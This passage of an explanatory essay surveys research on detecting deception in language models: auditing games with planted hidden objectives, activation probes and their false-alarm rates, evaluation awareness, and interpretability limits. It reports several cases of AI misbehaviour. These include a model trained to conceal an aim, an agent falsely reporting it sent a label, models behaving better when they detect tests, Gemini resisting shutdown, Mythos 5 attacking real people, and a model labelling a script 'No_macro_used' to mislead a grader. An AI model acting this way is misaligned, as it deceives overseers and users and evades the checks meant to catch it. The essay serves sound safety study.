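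Dennett's view applies the predictive criterion to minds. It covers all of a system's behaviour, including what the system does when it thinks nobody is watching. A careful deceiver differs from an honest model there, even if "it is honest" predicts everything it does in tests. Dennett's view therefore gives a reasonable account of what it would mean for a model to be deceptive, but it does not help anyone detect deception from tests that the model recognises.

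Ned Block raised the best-known objection by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. We could predict it well by treating it as a thoughtful person, yet Block denied that it would have any intelligence. A defender of Dennett can reply that no such machine could exist, because the list would be far too long.

Williams and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. We could define deception purely by behaviour, for example as persistently giving answers that users predictably misunderstand, but researchers who look for deception in a model's activations already assume that its inner states matter. Some have trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to tell whether a statement is true, and have described the result as the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that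 these probes often responded to something that coincided with truth only in the training examples. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it. In a later study, Marks and Max Tegmark altered activations along the direction their probe had found, and the models began to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

That result at least partly satisfies the requirement that the model use the state. Herrmann and Levinstein now think that a state can be more or less like a belief, depending on how well it meets several such requirements. This seems a sensible middle position between Dennett and those who require one inner part for each belief, because interventions can then help to answer the question. But a belief detector would show only that a model had said something it did not believe, not that it wanted to mislead anyone.

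### Auditing games

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting an aim in a model themselves, because they know what an investigation ought to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. Google DeepMind cites this exercise as an example of a proxy task that tests understanding.

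The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

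An auditor who had noticed only the chocolate could predict it in many of the model's recipes without knowing why the model added it. An auditor who knew that the model was trying to please reward models would also have reason to expect it to act on the other five biases in the list. The two might do equally well on new recipes, but only the second would have a reason to worry about the model's medical advice before seeing any.

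Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same investigation to AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Agents that could read the model's activations through a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found that the autoencoder's text described this as a known reward model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

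The result is less impressive as a test of real auditing because an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located activations related to reward model bias. When they used a later layer, the texts mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all of the training data, which mostly searched the later stages because they assumed the problem had started there. The autoencoder didn't help the agents with only first-stage text, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction. A plain text search can work better than a sophisticated method if the model's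 aim happens to be written down in the training data.

### Probes and false alarms

An audit examines a model before release, but a probe takes little enough compute to check everything a model writes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect misleading reports by agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps.

The tasks put agents under pressure, for instance by limiting how often they could query a service. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest agent scored higher on task completion.

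A language model compared the agents' reports with a record of what they had done and labelled the misleading ones. The researchers trained their probes on these labels and some invented dialogues. The probes scored 0.979 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and 1 is perfect, but they still missed much of the deception when false alarms were kept rare. They caught 56.8% of it when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

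How far anyone can trust an alarm depends on how common deception is:

share of alarms that are real = (d × c) ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of turns that are deceptive, c is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 turns and 100 of them are deceptive. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe catches about 57 of the 100 and raises about 1,998 false alarms on the rest, so only about one alarm in 36 is real.

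| Deceptive turns | Alarms that are real, 2% setting | Alarms that are real, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.002% |

The stricter setting makes alarms slightly less trustworthy. It halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real ones.

A probe like this could still help decide what to check more carefully. In the example, a person or a slower monitor who read only the 2,055 flagged turns would find more than half of the deception in about 2% of the material. A model that often deceived people would probably set off an alarm eventually, unless it always did so in a way the probe missed.

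Zhang and colleagues also ran the finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations rather than those of the agents that had done the tasks. The probes can therefore detect a report that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, but not an aim that left no trace in the text, and the error rates don't reflect this limitation. The researchers say their labels describe what the agents reported, not what the agents intended. A probe trained on such labels may be detecting habits as well as schemes, on the scale that Smith and colleagues borrow.

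### When the model recognises the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the strongest evidence that good test results can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, Sonnet had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with evaluation awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

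Someone who used Sonnet's earlier test results to predict its later ones would have been right but would have learned little about how it behaved elsewhere. The 8% figure doesn't measure its behaviour in ordinary use either. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the figure could be too low. The subtraction may also have had side effects that made the model behave worse for some other reason. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

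A model's responses don't always reveal its awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading the autoencoder's texts at 50 random points in each response. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of awareness in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten the responses never mentioned it. They also found signs in two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

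Nobody can check these readings against what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when they should. Rewriting a chemistry exam question as a casual request from someone in a laboratory ought to make a model less suspicious that it is being tested, and such rewrites tended to lower the measured awareness. Measured awareness also rose when the researchers added a direction associated with tests to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. This is reasonable evidence that the readings are related to awareness, but not that they give its true level. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the readings showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 points fell in the relevant passage.

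Later models seem even more aware that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed those choices. The criticism is fair, because awareness undermines a test only if it changes what the model does.

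A small experiment suggests that a model sometimes cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

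A model's belief that it is in a test can also serve as an excuse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these recreations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

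This makes it harder to accept a model's own account of why it misbehaved in a test. When Gemini resisted shutdown, its chain of thought sometimes suggested that the notice might be part of a puzzle, and that may well have been why it resisted. But Mythos 5 shows that a model can write such things without good grounds and act inconsistently with them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real.

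### Whether anyone can show that deception is absent

Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability could provide very reliable protection against deceptive AI, because a model would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its behaviour. He now argues that, although behavioural tests have deep flaws, people who focus on those flaws have not held interpretability to the same standard. Many features share the same units, and the best tools reproduce a model's activations only approximately. An investigator who finds no sign of deception therefore can't be sure that it isn't in the part the tools missed. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%.

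To get around this, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Nanda agreed in part but doubted that researchers could be sure what they were leaving out, since a feature may not mean quite what they think. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many parts that each made sense alone. The proposal is still a long way from being practical. Another reader estimated that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover.

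Nanda concludes that developers should combine many imperfect methods. They can read the chain of thought, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. They can question several copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up a situation in which a scheming model would be tempted to act. Examining activations is another method, valuable mainly because it is likely to fail in different cases from the others. Some of these methods may be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

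Nanda's conclusion is compatible with Gao's point in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that mechanisms matter most where behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, as with scheming. Finding a pattern of activations that is ten times as likely in a deceptive model as in an honest one makes the odds of deception ten times as high, though it doesn't prove deception. But knowing that ratio requires examples of both kinds of model.

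A commenter on Gao's essay gave another reason to want deeper understanding. If developers train a model until a signal of deception disappears, they may teach it to hide the signal and keep deceiving. If they understood what had gone wrong, they might be able to correct the cause instead.

Developers have to decide whether to release models before this question is settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The evidence includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its tests of them. The report does not claim to rule out such misalignment, and it lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

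### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most examples with a known answer come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. A method that works on them may not work on a model that became deceptive on its own, depending on how similar the two kinds of model are.

Smith and colleagues think that deliberately training flaws into models is a promising way to study deception but leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Researchers know what they trained a model to do, but that doesn't tell them what it believes or why it acts. One well-known set of these models, called model organisms, was trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Later work suggested that they may be responding to the phrase by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A detector that caught every one of them might still miss a model that works out what its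 overseers believe.

The model in the auditing game had a more elaborate aim, but its training data included documents that described the aim in plain English. This probably made the aim easier to find, both for agents searching the training data and for an autoencoder that put activations into words. A model that learned through ordinary training to pursue high scores might have no phrase like "reward model bias" linked to its behavior.

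Testing on planted flaws could also understate the advantage of reading a model's activations over questioning it. Companies put much more effort into making their commercial models seem friendly and honest than researchers put into polishing a model organism. Asking a model about its secrets, or starting its reply for it, may therefore work better on a model organism than on a commercial model that had something to hide.

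Autoencoders have helped researchers trace at least one flaw that nobody planted to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, often before anything in the message hinted at this. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that the method can help with natural flaws, but the model had no reason to conceal this one, and anyone could see it in the output.

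A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to deception. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of instructions. It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written output did not explain why. The autoencoder's texts described the variable as a way to mislead whatever was grading the work. If that is right, the model was trying to give someone a false belief for a purpose, and no researcher had asked it to. But autoencoders sometimes invent details, and the model might have learned to add reassuring labels by habit. A better test, as with the dog and its sceptical owner, would be to change what the model has reason to expect. For example, researchers could tell it that the grader will search the script for macros and ignore its labels, then see whether it still adds the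 variable.
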